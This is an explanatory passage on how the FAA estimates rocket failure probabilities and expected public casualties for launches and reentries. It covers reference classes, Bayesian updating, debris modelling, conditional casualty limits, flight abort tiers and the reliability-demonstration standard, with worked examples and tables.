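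Failure rates vary even among new operators. In the draft circular, the FAA looked at the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, which produced 19 failures in 67 attempts. It sorted these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine.

| Group | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 4 | 71% |
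| Medium | 4 | 23 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 21 | 19% |

The "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" one. To decide which differences are real, the FAA plots the range of failure probabilities plausible given each group's record. The curve for the "high" group hardly overlaps the others, which justifies treating it as a separate class. The "low" and "medium" curves largely overlap, so the analyst has no good reason to separate those groups.

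Without such a test, a company could keep redefining "similar" until only reliable rockets counted as similar to its own. The FAA asks for criteria with a logical basis as well as a statistical one. For example, it says nobody should exclude every fourth flight, even if there were a statistical case for doing so. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer flights. The FAA admitted in 2005 that there were so few first launches that grouping them by every factor it considered relevant might be impractical.

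### What two successful flights show

Once a rocket has flown twice, the estimate of its failure probability has to take its own record into account. The FAA has repeatedly changed how much weight to give that record. In 2000 it proposed a fixed failure probability of 0.31 for a rocket's first 15 flights, 0.10 for the next 15, and the rocket's own historical failure rate after that. This was simple, but it gave a company no credit for 14 successes in a row, and a rocket with 30 flights and no failures would have had a failure probability of zero.

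The FAA's 2005 guide replaced the fixed numbers with a table based on the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of failures in a series of independent flights. Take a rocket with two flights and no failures. If its failure probability is p, the chance of two successes is (1 − p)². The FAA used a 60% confidence interval, which leaves 20% on each side. The upper confidence bound is therefore the value of p at which a record this good would occur only 20% of the time:

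(1 − p)² = 0.20

1 − p = 0.447

p = 0.553

The lower bound is zero. The table's reference estimate is halfway between the two bounds, at 0.276, which rounds to 0.28. So after two flights without a failure, the FAA would have assumed that the rocket fails more than once in every four launches.

The true probability of failure could easily be higher than the estimate of 0.276. In its 2016 rule, the FAA cited this case to show how uncertain such estimates are, and put the chance that the true value is at least twice the estimate, or about 0.55, at about 20%.

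The FAA's wording is a little loose. A rocket that fails 55% of the time has a 20% chance of completing two flights without a failure. That is not quite the same as a 20% chance that a rocket with two successful flights fails at least 55% of the time. To calculate the second probability, an analyst has to say how likely she thought each failure rate was before the flights. If she thought every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability is 0.447³, or about 9%. If she knew that the developer had never built a rocket before, the probability would be higher.

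The table leaves out this kind of prior knowledge. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the guide started from the upper confidence bound on the failure rate of similar vehicles. For the records above, that bound is about 0.86 for first-time developers and 0.40 for experienced ones, before any adjustments. After two successes, the table gives both groups 0.28. The estimate for first-time developers therefore falls by two-thirds in two flights, partly because the method switches from the top of the confidence interval to the middle.

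The FAA now prefers a Bayesian update, in which the analyst starts from the record of similar vehicles and adds the rocket's own flights as they happen. One simple version adds half a failure and half a success to the totals, which prevents a short record from producing an estimate of exactly zero or one. Suppose a rocket from the high group flies twice without failing. That group had 10 failures and 4 successes, so the new estimate is

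(10 + 0.5) / (14 + 2 + 1) = 0.62

For a rocket from the other two groups taken together, with 9 failures and 44 successes, the same two flights give

(9 + 0.5) / (53 + 2 + 1) = 0.17

This is more sensible than giving both rockets 0.28, but the estimates can be slow to change. The rocket from the high group would need more than 20 flights without a failure to get down to 0.28, because the calculation counts other companies' failures as if they were the rocket's own. The analyst can reduce this effect by giving each earlier flight a weight between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (fully equivalent). A weight of one half lowers the estimate of 0.62 to 0.55. Once the rocket has a long record that clearly differs from that of the rockets it was grouped with, the company may drop them from the calculation.

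The FAA also wants companies to check their method after each failure by comparing the number of flights since the previous failure with 1 / (1.5 × P), where P is the predicted failure probability. If the prediction was 5%, another failure within 13 flights of the last one should prompt a review. Such a review is weak evidence that the method is wrong, because the next failure has a 49% chance of coming that soon even if 5% is exactly right, and only a 75% chance if the true rate is 10%.

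### Dividing the probability among kinds of failure

The regulation requires the analyst to divide the total failure probability among the phases of flight and the failure modes (the ways a rocket can fail), because the total alone isn't enough to predict where debris will fall. For example, a rocket that loses thrust drops along its path, while one whose steering jams may turn toward a town.

To describe a failure mode, the analyst specifies which part failed, what the vehicle did as a result, and when. "Loss of thrust" is too vague, because a broken pump, a computer shutdown or an empty tank can all cause it. The cause matters when the analyst uses another rocket's failure history, because the same fault can affect two rockets differently, as when an engine failure stops a single-engine rocket but only slows one with several engines.

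Some plausible failures have never happened to any similar rocket, but it would be rash to give them a probability of zero. The FAA recommends the same Bayesian approach here. For example, if three failure modes have caused 3, 1 and 0 past failures, an analyst might add half a failure to each count and assign the modes 64%, 27% and 9% of the total failure probability.

When the data leave room for doubt, analysts can defensibly give the same rocket different failure probabilities at different launch sites, because the cautious estimate depends on when a failure would most endanger the public. In one of the FAA's examples, a failing rocket is equally likely to fail in its first or second stage, give or take ten percentage points. Launches from Vandenberg in California expose the public mainly during the first stage, so the analyst should put 60% of the probability on that stage and 40% on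 the second. Launches from Cape Canaveral expose the public more during the second stage, so the analyst should put 60% on the second stage instead.

For simple capsules returning from low orbit, the FAA lets analysts skip most of this work. The analyst assumes that every credible kind of failure is certain to happen in every phase where it could occur. These probabilities add up to far more than 100%, so the calculation overstates the risk. If the result is still within the limit, perhaps because the capsule comes down in a very sparsely populated area, the analyst doesn't need to estimate how reliable the capsule is.

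### Why adding up the parts predicts too few failures

Engineers can also estimate failure probability without a record of whole rockets. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the results. This is attractive for a new rocket because its components may have long histories even if the rocket has never flown.

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), Cross of NASA and Vesely, a NASA retiree, reported that new rockets had failed significantly more often on early flights than such assessments predicted. They used a database of launches from 1980 to 2017 that records each vehicle's design, flight outcomes and causes of failure. From it they took the first two flights of new vehicles by experienced developers, defined as those with at least five successful launches. Of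 these 151 attempts, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, with confidence bounds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7.

They attribute the shortfall to the fact that the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, whose makers have already found and removed many of its faults through testing and flight. A new rocket still has those faults. Somebody may have made a design error or installed a part badly, quality control may have missed a defect, or the rocket may meet conditions in flight that its designers did not expect. A component's past reliability doesn't reveal any of this, because the component may work perfectly and still be wrong for this rocket.

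Systematic errors also make failures depend on one another. Suppose a rocket has two guidance computers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If both run the same faulty software, the fault disables both at once, so the chance of losing both is the chance that the fault appears. Testing the whole rocket together could reveal such problems, but developers can do only limited testing of this kind before the first flight.

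Cross and Vesely still used component failure rates, but they counted failures on those first two flights so that the rates included early faults. Upper-stage liquid engines, for instance, failed 3 times in 148 uses, and nose fairings failed to separate properly 3 times in 149. They then applied these rates to a hypothetical rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines, and got a failure probability of 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5. This is higher than the average of 1 in 10 because the rocket has more engines than most.

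If a rocket has no failures, its estimated probability of failure falls from 0.134 before the first flight to 0.070 after one flight, 0.024 after five and 0.013 after ten. A first flight can therefore be ten times as risky as a flight of the same rocket once it has matured.

The next step in their method relies more on judgement. A developer with a good assurance programme, which looks for faults before launch, can receive credit for flights that never happened. In their example, the solid boosters, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment came from earlier rockets, so they treated these parts as if they had already flown five times on the new one. This cut the estimate from 0.134 to about 0.09. Full credit would cut it to 0.013, about a tenth of the original figure, before the rocket's first flight. Cross and Vesely ask for documented reasons for any credit. This is necessary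 because overconfidence about undiscovered faults made the older assessments too optimistic.

Their figure of 1 in 10 may also understate how likely a completely new design is to fail, because they counted significantly modified rockets as new. Their list includes nine configurations of the Atlas V and nine of the Delta IV, many of which share most of their hardware.

### How far sound estimates can differ

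The methods above can be compared on a single case, a rocket that has flown twice without a failure.

| Method | Estimated failure probability for the next flight |
|---|---|
| FAA's fixed values, proposed in 2000 | 0.31 |
| FAA's binomial table, 2005 | 0.28 |
| Bayesian update, new operator in the high group | 0.62 |
| Bayesian update, new operator in the other groups | 0.17 |
| Cross and Vesely, hypothetical rocket from an experienced developer | 0.048 |

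Some of this spread is legitimate, because the last three rows describe different developers. But an experienced developer could have used either the binomial table or Cross and Vesely's method, and the binomial table gives a result almost six times as high. If the lower figure put a launch exactly at the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, the higher one would put it at nearly 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the company would not get its licence.

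Estimated failure rates depend heavily on definitions. For new rockets from experienced developers, the FAA's guide gives a failure rate of 28%, while Cross and Vesely give 10%. The two sources cover different years, define experience differently and differ on how much a rocket must change before it counts as new. Neither figure is wrong, but a regulator using either one needs to know what counted as a new rocket.

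A long launch record helps, but it still leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. Suppose a rocket has failed 8 times in 200 launches. Dividing gives a failure rate of 4%. An analyst who gives the older failures less weight, because the company has since fixed their causes, might estimate 2%. Even if every launch is weighted equally, the record is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2% to 8%, so it can't show which estimate is right.

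The FAA defended its rounding of the limit by citing the 40% gap between two estimates for one Falcon 9 flight. A gap that large could decide whether a launch may go ahead. If one method gives 120 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties and another gives 168 × 10⁻⁶, which is 40% higher, the launch passes under the first method and fails under the second.

Rocket analysts can at least argue about these differences in a disciplined way, because they have flights to count, a definition of failure that does not depend on whether the customer was satisfied, and a reference class they can defend to someone with no stake in the launch. The reference class is the hardest of these to obtain for a really new vehicle. As Cross and Vesely warn, a rocket with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has, and past flights cannot show how often that will happen, however they are weighted.

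## Turning a possible failure into expected casualties

Most rocket failures hurt no bystanders because the debris lands where there are no people. In a flight safety analysis, an analyst estimates the remaining risk by tracing each possible failure from the moment the rocket goes wrong to the people who might be underneath. The FAA's advisory circular *High Fidelity Flight Safety Analysis* (AC 450.115-1B, 2024) describes one method the agency accepts.

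### From a failed flight to pieces on the ground

The analyst starts by simulating flights. Some are normal, with small differences in wind, thrust and weight. In others, a failure stops the engine, for instance, or sends the rocket into a slow or sharp turn. Each failed flight continues until the rocket breaks up, hits the ground or reaches orbit. The analyst needs the rocket's mass, thrust and aerodynamic data, the loads at which its structure breaks, and the probability of each failure. If the rocket has a flight abort system, the analysis has to include the delay before the system acts and the chance that it doesn't work.

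The analyst next lists the pieces, which usually number in the hundreds or thousands. They work from drawings, photographs, parts weights and findings from earlier accidents and tests. The list depends on how the rocket breaks up, regardless of the initial fault. A solid-fuel motor that bursts late in its burn is full of hot gas at high pressure and can throw fragments out at close to the speed of sound. A rocket that hits the ground whole is listed as a single piece, but it may flatten a building.

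For liquid-fuel rockets, the FAA has drawn a rough guide from past debris analyses. If a fully fuelled stage explodes and its empty weight is W pounds, the number of fragments heavier than 300 grams is typically between

2.5 × W^0.52 and 7.5 × W^0.52

A stage that weighs 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes) empty would therefore break into about 430 to 1,290 such fragments.

Where a fragment lands depends largely on its ballistic coefficient,

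β = W / (C × A)

where W is now the fragment's weight, C its drag coefficient and A the area it presents to the air. A dense engine part has a high β and keeps most of its speed. A sheet of light panelling has a low β, slows down quickly and drifts with the wind. The analyst puts similar fragments into groups and simulates the fall of each group, typically 300 to 500 times, varying the wind, the drag, the lift and the push from the explosion. The landing points give a map of where that kind of fragment is likely to fall.

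Wind matters so much that a launch is often acceptable in some winds and not in others. For a calculation during the countdown, the FAA wants wind measurements less than six hours old or an official forecast, which is usually good enough for up to 72 hours. The agency removed the section on estimating drag in the lower atmosphere from the 2024 edition of its guidance and plans to replace it in the next edition.

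### Who would be hurt

A fragment's *casualty area* is the area of ground on which it would kill or seriously injure anyone standing there. In the simplest version, the analyst treats the fragment as a disc of radius r and the person as a disc with a radius of one foot, or about 0.3 metres:

casualty area = π × (r + 0.3)²

A piece the size of a fist has a casualty area of about 0.4 square metres, nearly all of it due to the width of the person. A panel with a radius of one metre has a casualty area of more than 5 square metres. The casualty area of the whole break-up is the sum of the areas for all the fragments, typically 770 to 1,150 square metres for the 20,000-pound stage. Past analyses agree better on this total area than on the number of fragments.

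A fuller calculation includes the ground over which a fragment bounces, slides or rolls, and the chance that a hit causes a serious injury. If everyone within 10 square metres has a 50% chance of serious injury, the effective casualty area is 5 square metres. The analyst can ignore a fragment that lands with less than about 15 joules of energy, provided the energy isn't concentrated on a small area. A 1.5-kilogram weight dropped from one metre lands with roughly 15 joules.

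Roofs change these areas, so the FAA sorts buildings into four classes, from mobile homes to large commercial buildings, and gives casualty areas for each. The lightest fragments it considers don't get through any of the four roofs, but heavier ones do and may bring down parts of the roof. People on lower floors are safer, but to save work an analyst may assume that everyone is on the top floor.

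Analysts have to treat ships separately because the people aboard can drown. A fragment of about 270 grams can punch a hole in a small wooden boat, while it takes one of nearly 3 tonnes to sink a large cargo ship. If a ship would sink before rescuers could reach it, the analyst counts its whole deck as casualty area.

The analyst then needs to know where people are. The regulation in eCFR requires data on how they are distributed by location and time, and among buildings and vehicles. A simpler federal method for launch sites, reproduced on CustomsMobile, uses small census areas within 100 nautical miles of the launch point, but beyond that it allows grid squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. In much of the United States, such a square covers around 10,000 square kilometres. Averaging the population over that area ignores where the towns are, which matters if debris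 is more likely to fall on a town than on the empty land around it.

Falling debris is usually easier to model than the other two hazards. Some propellants are poisonous, and a tank may break open and leak them without exploding. The analyst estimates where such a spill could happen, how much liquid would escape and how the vapour would spread.

For explosions, the analyst converts the propellant into an equivalent weight of TNT, Y, which depends on the type of propellant and how fast it hits the ground. The pressure at a distance d depends on d / Y^(1/3), so an explosion eight times as large produces the same pressure twice as far away. People who go indoors to be safe from debris may be in more danger from a blast, because windows can shatter. In the debris analysis, the FAA lets analysts ignore blast pressures below 2 pounds per square inch for people outdoors, but the threshold is 0.25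 pounds per square inch for people near windows. Flying glass is also the main concern in the separate analysis of distant blast, which must consider the types of window, the weather and the time of day.

### The formula, with an example

For debris, the analyst combines these results by adding up every failure mode i and every place j:

Ec = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢ × Qᵢⱼ × Aᵢⱼ × Dⱼ

- Pᵢ is the probability of failure mode i.
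- Qᵢⱼ is the probability that debris reaches place j if that failure happens.
- Aᵢⱼ is the casualty area of the debris that lands there, adjusted for shelter.
- Dⱼ is the number of people per unit of area.

Multiplying the last two terms gives the average number of casualties if the debris arrives. The analyst adds the expected casualties from toxic release and distant blast separately.

Suppose that a rocket has a failure probability of 0.02, that only one populated strip of land is within reach, and that debris has a 0.1 chance of reaching it after a failure. The casualty area is 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres, and 50 people live on each square kilometre. If debris lands in the strip, it causes an average of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 casualties. So

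Ec = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001

which is exactly the limit.

If the strip covers 100 square kilometres, 5,000 people live there. Each has an individual risk of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.001 / 100, or one in 50 million, far below the individual limit of one in a million. The launch reaches the collective limit only because the risks to all 5,000 people are added together.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

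| Change | Ec | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Chance of reaching the strip falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Casualty area rises from 1,000 to 1,150 square metres | 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes, after rounding |
| Population density rises from 50 to 500 per square kilometre | 1 × 10⁻³ | No |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% change in any one of them changes Ec by 10%. But some inputs can vary much more than others. The casualty area of a given rocket may vary by a few tens of percent, while population density can differ by a factor of ten or more between farmland and a town. A company that exceeds the limit will therefore often do better to change the flight path than to redesign the rocket. It can also clear people from the area, launch when fewer people are there, or wait for a better wind.

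The single figure of 0.1 for the chance of reaching the strip hides another effect. Suppose the rocket loses thrust with a probability of 0.015, after which debris reaches the strip 5% of the time. Its steering fails with a probability of 0.005, after which debris reaches the strip 25% of the time. The total is the same:

0.015 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.002 = 0.02 × 0.1

Steering causes only a quarter of the failures but more than 60% of the risk, so an engineer who wants to protect the public should work on the steering first. The regulation requires companies to identify the phase of flight, the hazard and the failure mode that contribute most to each type of risk. They must also list the ten population centres with the highest collective risk, and any other centre whose collective risk exceeds 1% of the limit.

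### Natural variation and ignorance

As the dispute over rounding showed, the uncertainty in Ec is partly natural variation (aleatory uncertainty) and partly ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Some inputs involve both. For example, the number of people on a beach varies with the hour, and the survey that counted them may be out of date.

The difference affects what a company can do about the uncertainty. In the example, suppose the wind blows toward the strip on one day in five. On those days debris has a 0.3 chance of reaching the strip after a failure, compared with 0.05 on other days. The average is still 0.1, but Ec is 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the bad days and 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the good ones. The company can wait for a good day, but it can't use the average to justify launching on a bad one, because the risk has to be within the limit in the actual flight conditions.

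Delaying a launch does not correct a mistaken estimate of the rocket's reliability. If the true failure probability is 0.04 and the analyst thinks it is 0.02, the launch is twice as dangerous as the company believes, whatever day it takes place. Only more evidence can correct the error. The rocket's flights gradually provide evidence about its failure probability, but almost none about how it breaks up unless it breaks up.

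Errors in several inputs also multiply. If each of the four inputs in the example could be wrong by a factor of two, the true Ec could be as much as 16 times the estimate, but only if all four errors were in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more typical combined error is a factor of four, which would put Ec between 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴.

The model itself may also be wrong. The FAA's circular defines uncertainty as imperfect knowledge of the inputs and expressly excludes the definition of the models. The regulation requires a debris analysis to account for uncertainty in the modelling method too. This is right, because an analyst who forgets that a stage can keep thrusting after the rocket breaks up will get the wrong answer even if she has accurate wind data.

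### What makes an analysis valid

Section 450.101(g) of the regulation sets the standard for any analysis a company uses to show that it meets the limits. The analysis must use accurate data and science, and its statistics must be sound. Its results must also be "consistent with or more conservative than" those from past mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks, such as methods that model the physics in more detail. The FAA's *Describing Flight Safety Analysis Methods* (2024) explains how reviewers apply this standard, and notes that a company can't avoid it by proposing an equally safe alternative.

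Carefully measured data can still fail the test. A drag measurement at low speed, for example, may be useless for a fragment falling at several times the speed of sound. For scientific principles, the FAA borrows the criteria that the US Supreme Court gave judges in 1993 for deciding whether to admit expert evidence. They include whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has passed peer review, and how often it is wrong. A company may use a new theory but must test it first. The agency is more cautious about statistics and encourages companies to stick to generally accepted methods.

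A reviewer first checks that the description of the method covers everything it should. Specialists then examine it and normally rate its maturity from 0 (not complete enough to assess) to 5 (needs only minor corrections). The FAA's invented example of a description that would fail is a single sentence saying that the company calculates impact points with an in-house tool that allows for air density and wind. A reviewer can't tell from this what physics the tool includes or where its data come from. The acceptable version is under 200 words but names the equations, the time step, the model of the Earth and the source of the weather data. According to the agency, companies most often fail because they overlook an important assumption or don't justify one.

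The comparison with benchmarks is the hardest part of the test to satisfy. A good benchmark is one that the company did not use to build its model and that comes from conditions close to those of the planned flight. Few exist, because most failures happen over the ocean, where, the FAA says, people seldom see or recover much of the debris. When a rocket does come down on land, investigators tend to look for the part that caused the accident, and their final report often doesn't say how much debris they found. Search parties also find large pieces more easily than small ones, so an analyst who fits a model to the recovered pieces alone will predict too few small fragments, which are a particular danger to aircraft.

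The breakup of the space shuttle Columbia over land in 2003 left an unusually full record of falling debris. The shuttle shed about 90,000 pieces over several minutes. The official inquiry, CAIB, mapped where searchers had found debris and studied how wind and ballistic coefficient affect where pieces land. Analysts can use this record to check how they model debris falling from a rocket that explodes a minute after liftoff. It is a poor guide to how many pieces such a rocket would produce, because Columbia was a winged vehicle returning from orbit with a damaged heat shield. Even the shuttle's external fuel tanks, which also broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere, produced far fewer pieces.

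Where benchmarks are missing, a company can use assumptions that overstate the risk. The most cautious assumption is that everyone in a populated place becomes a casualty if any debris reaches it. This saves a lot of work, but in the example it would raise Ec from 0.0001 to 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 10. It is practical only where debris is very unlikely to land near anyone.

The FAA points out that it isn't always obvious which assumption is the cautious one. Assuming that debris spreads over a wider area can raise or lower the calculated risk, depending on where people are. If the spread follows a normal distribution and the analyst doubles its width, the calculated risk rises about sevenfold for a village three of the original standard deviations from the centre, but falls to a quarter for a village at the centre. Assuming that no fragments melt can also understate the risk, because a fragment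 that loses mass slows down and may land among different people.

Companies can choose how cautious to make their risk estimates. Detailed models cost more but often let a company fly with fewer restrictions, a benefit that a company with a remote launch site has little reason to pay for. Two launches with the same calculated Ec may therefore pose quite different risks, because one company may have deliberately overestimated its Ec while the other spent heavily on detailed modelling to bring its figure down to the limit.

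## Limits that ignore how likely a failure is

A company can bring its expected casualties, Ec, within the limit by showing that its rocket seldom fails. But Wilde points out that the failure probability is typically the least certain number in the calculation. When the FAA rewrote its launch rules in 2020, it added a second test that leaves this number out. The analyst assumes the failure has happened and works out how many people it would hurt on average.

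The FAA's older rules had already set a limit of this kind for unproven reusable vehicles. Expected casualties could not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴, calculated as if the vehicle were certain to fail. Nobody knew how often such vehicles would fail, so the agency thought it best to limit the harm a failure could do. A vehicle whose failure could do too much harm was not allowed to fly over populated areas.

The FAA's old rules for expendable rockets made practically every orbital rocket carry the same highly reliable abort system, however few people lived under its path. In its proposal for the new rules, the FAA (2019) called this "essentially a one-size-fits-all approach". The FAA had repeatedly waived parts of the old rules on the grounds that a failure would cause fewer than 0.01 casualties on average. Industry advisers had asked for three tiers of requirements based on risk, and the FAA agreed to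 have tiers but based them on the consequences of a failure. Under the new test, a rocket whose failures would hurt almost nobody no longer needs an abort system.

### What counts as the failure

*Conditional expected casualties*, written CEc, are the average number of casualties if a given failure happens. To find them, the analyst divides the failure's contribution to Ec by its probability:

CEc = Ec(failure) / P(failure)

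Take the earlier launch with a failure probability of 0.02, a 0.1 chance that debris then reaches the populated strip, and an average of 0.05 casualties if it does. Its Ec is exactly at the collective limit, but its conditional value is

CEc = 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻³

which is five times the conditional limit of 1 × 10⁻³. A more reliable rocket would do no better:

| Failure probability | Ec (limit 1 × 10⁻⁴) | CEc (limit 1 × 10⁻³) |
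|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻³, fails | 5 × 10⁻³, fails |
| 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻⁴, passes | 5 × 10⁻³, fails |
| 0.002 | 1 × 10⁻⁵, passes | 5 × 10⁻³, fails |

To pass without an abort system, the company would have to change where the debris goes or how many people are underneath. It could choose a path where debris reaches the strip 2% of the time instead of 10%, or one over land with 10 people per square kilometre instead of 50.

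For most established rockets the conditional limit is the stricter of the two. If no failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ casualties on average, Ec can't exceed the failure probability times 1 × 10⁻³. For a rocket that fails on at most one flight in ten, that is never more than 1 × 10⁻⁴. (This leaves aside people in controlled areas, whom the conditional test doesn't count.)

The result depends heavily on which event the analyst counts as "the failure", and Wilde mentions this as a difficulty in designing the test. In the example, a rocket that loses thrust sends debris to the strip 5% of the time, which gives a conditional value of 2.5 × 10⁻³. A rocket whose steering fails does so 25% of the time, which gives 1.25 × 10⁻². The figure of 5 × 10⁻³ is the average of these two values, weighted by how often each failure occurs. If the analyst instead assumed that debris had already reached the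 strip, the value would be 0.05.

The FAA's guidance, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), settles this by having the analyst calculate CEc separately for each kind of failure in each second of flight. Only the highest value counts, so the rocket in the example has a CEc of at least 1.25 × 10⁻². The intervals are short because long ones would average towns with empty country. Suppose a failure would cause 0.02 expected casualties during the one second when a town is in range, and none during the other 99 seconds of a burn. The average over the whole burn would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the launch would pass.

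The test covers every "reasonably foreseeable" failure. The FAA takes this to mean any failure, however improbable, that a methodical assessment of the whole system would identify, and it doesn't count brainstorming as methodical.

The test leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is how likely a failure is, but the calculation still involves probabilities. The analyst has to estimate how the vehicle would break up, where the debris would go given the wind, and how many people would be there. The FAA asks for at least 300 simulated failures of each kind in each interval, and for 75% confidence that the true value is below the limit.

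Like Ec, CEc is an average, so it has the same value for one casualty as for a hundred casualties that are a hundred times less likely, even though the rule is meant to prevent accidents with many casualties. A *risk profile* would show the difference, because it plots the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA is willing to consider one as an alternative but warns that it may take much more work.

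The 2003 break-up of the space shuttle Columbia shows how strict the limit is. Wilde describes a study for the official inquiry that calculated the average number of casualties to expect on the ground, given the break-up. It was 0.14 if only the debris that searchers recovered came down, and 0.36 if the whole orbiter did. Even the lower figure is 140 times the present conditional limit. The inquiry put the chance of at least one casualty at about one in five, so the likely outcome was that nobody would be hurt, though some people had called it a miracle that nobody was. If Columbia had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston, the chance would have been between 89% and 98%.

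### Flight abort and the 1 × 10⁻² level

Under section 450.101(c), a company must protect people in uncontrolled areas during every phase of flight, and it can do so in any of three ways:

- use flight abort;
- show that no reasonably foreseeable failure has a CEc above 1 × 10⁻³;
- demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough.

A traditional abort system has explosive charges on the rocket, equipment on the ground that tracks it, and a radio link between them. Before the flight, analysts draw limit lines on a map. If the rocket crosses one, an officer or a computer ends the flight by setting off the charges or cutting the thrust. The debris then lands short of the people the lines protect, and the propellant disperses in the air instead of exploding on the ground.

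The abort system's required reliability depends on what would happen without it, so the analyst calculates CEc as if the rocket had no such system. The FAA proposed the reliabilities below in 2019.

| Highest CEc without an abort | Abort system needed for this rule | Proposed design reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 × 10⁻³ | None | – |
| 1 × 10⁻³ to 1 × 10⁻² | One that meets section 450.143 | 0.975 at 95% confidence |
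| Above 1 × 10⁻² | One that meets the stricter section 450.145 | 0.999 at 95% confidence |

An abort system with a reliability of 0.975 fails one time in 40. If a rocket failure would cause an average of 0.01 casualties without an abort, the system reduces that average to 0.01 / 40 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. A system with a reliability of 0.999 fails one time in 1,000, so it can reduce an average of one casualty to 1 × 10⁻³. Neither figure includes people hurt by debris from the abort itself, which a separate limit covers.

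In the worked example, an analyst who grouped both kinds of failure together would get 5 × 10⁻³ and choose the less demanding system. But she has to treat them separately, and because the figure for the steering failure is 1.25 × 10⁻², the company must fit the more dependable system. The FAA advises companies to settle this while designing the vehicle, because adding an abort system during preparations for a particular launch is rarely feasible. The initial guidance for companies that qualify for the less demanding system, in the Federal Register (2025), applied only to single-use systems and did not cover their software or tracking equipment.

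The FAA gave several reasons for the level of 1 × 10⁻². It had used the same figure in its waivers. The figure also follows from government rules on storing explosives, which allow one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet, since a person takes up about 6 square feet. It is also close to the average number of people on the ground killed in a fatal light aircraft accident. Of 12,644 such accidents between 1982 and 2019, 117 killed somebody on the ground, and the average was about 0.01 deaths per accident.

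The 1 × 10⁻³ level determines whether a rocket needs an abort system at all. In 2019 the FAA said little more in its defence than that it was ten times lower than 1 × 10⁻² and would keep the public safe in combination with the other limits. The margin over light aircraft is wider than ten, because the aircraft figure counts only deaths, and casualties on the ground are about three times as common. A rocket failure at the limit would therefore do about a thirtieth of the harm of an average light-aircraft crash. Such a wide margin can be justified because a rocket that fails on one flight in 50 fails 2,500 times as often as a light aircraft has a fatal accident.

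### Where 87,000 flights comes from

An airliner would fail the conditional test, because a crash kills about one person on the ground on average, roughly a thousand times the limit for rockets. Airliners are allowed to fly over cities because fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. A rocket is meant to be able to qualify in the same way, by demonstrating its reliability.

The FAA bases its standard on the accident records of light aircraft and airliners. Light aircraft have about 8 fatal accidents per million flights, which kill an average of 0.01 people on the ground per accident, while airliners have about 0.8 per million, which kill an average of one. The agency joins these two points with a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so a vehicle whose failures would do more harm has to be more reliable. The least strict target on the line is the light-aircraft rate of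 8 × 10⁻⁶ per flight.

The number of flights needed, n, follows from the same binomial formula as the FAA's 2005 table. At 50% confidence, a vehicle has demonstrated a failure rate of p if a vehicle that really failed at that rate would have had only a 50% chance of flying n times without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.693 / 0.000008 ≈ 86,600

which the FAA gives as 87,000. And 50% is a low level of confidence. At 95%, the level in the table of abort systems, the same calculation gives about 374,000 flights. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement at 50% confidence from 87,000 flights to about 210,000.

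No rocket is close to this. When the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee reported in March 2026, the FAA had licensed just over 900 launches and 54 reentries, spread over many kinds of vehicle. The trade group CSF (2026) counts 204 US-licensed operations in 2025, a record. Even if a single type of rocket made 1,000 launches a year, roughly the total the government expects by 2030, and never failed, it would need 87 years. A capsule that returned 20 times a year would need more than 4,000 years.

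The FAA expects that at first only an aircraft carrying a rocket to its release point could qualify through demonstrated reliability, and then only with an airworthiness certificate and a long flight history. Still, it is reasonable to require that a vehicle fail as rarely as an aircraft if its failures would do as much harm.

### The objection from reentry vehicles

The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee argues that reentry vehicles can't comply in any of the three ways, however well their makers build them.

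The paper says flight abort doesn't work for reentry vehicles. Most of the danger to the public comes after the engines have finished firing, so cutting the thrust wouldn't help. Blowing up a capsule would scatter the debris that the rule is supposed to keep off people, and explosives are undesirable on a vehicle that carries a crew or docks with the International Space Station. A winged vehicle could in theory steer away from a town, but not if its control surfaces have failed. The vehicle is also moving so fast that by the time anyone noticed the failure, an abort might only move the debris from one town to another.

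The committee says the conditional limit doesn't suit them either. A rocket leaving Florida can spend the dangerous part of its flight over the sea, but a vehicle returning from orbit often has to cross land to reach its landing site. Because the calculation leaves out the probability of failure, even a vehicle that is extremely unlikely to fail will exceed the limit "solely due to population overflight." The remaining option is to demonstrate reliability, which takes 87,000 flights. The committee says operators therefore routinely ask for waivers or for approval of an equivalent, and that some operations the FAA used to license are no longer allowed without one.

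The committee wants the FAA to waive the conditional limit immediately for all reentry vehicles and for aircraft that carry rockets. In the longer run, it wants the FAA to remove the number from the regulation and instead require companies to show that an event with multiple casualties on uncontrolled land is "extremely remote", a standard the FAA already applies to some other hazards. The three current ways of complying would move into guidance, alongside others such as hazard analysis.

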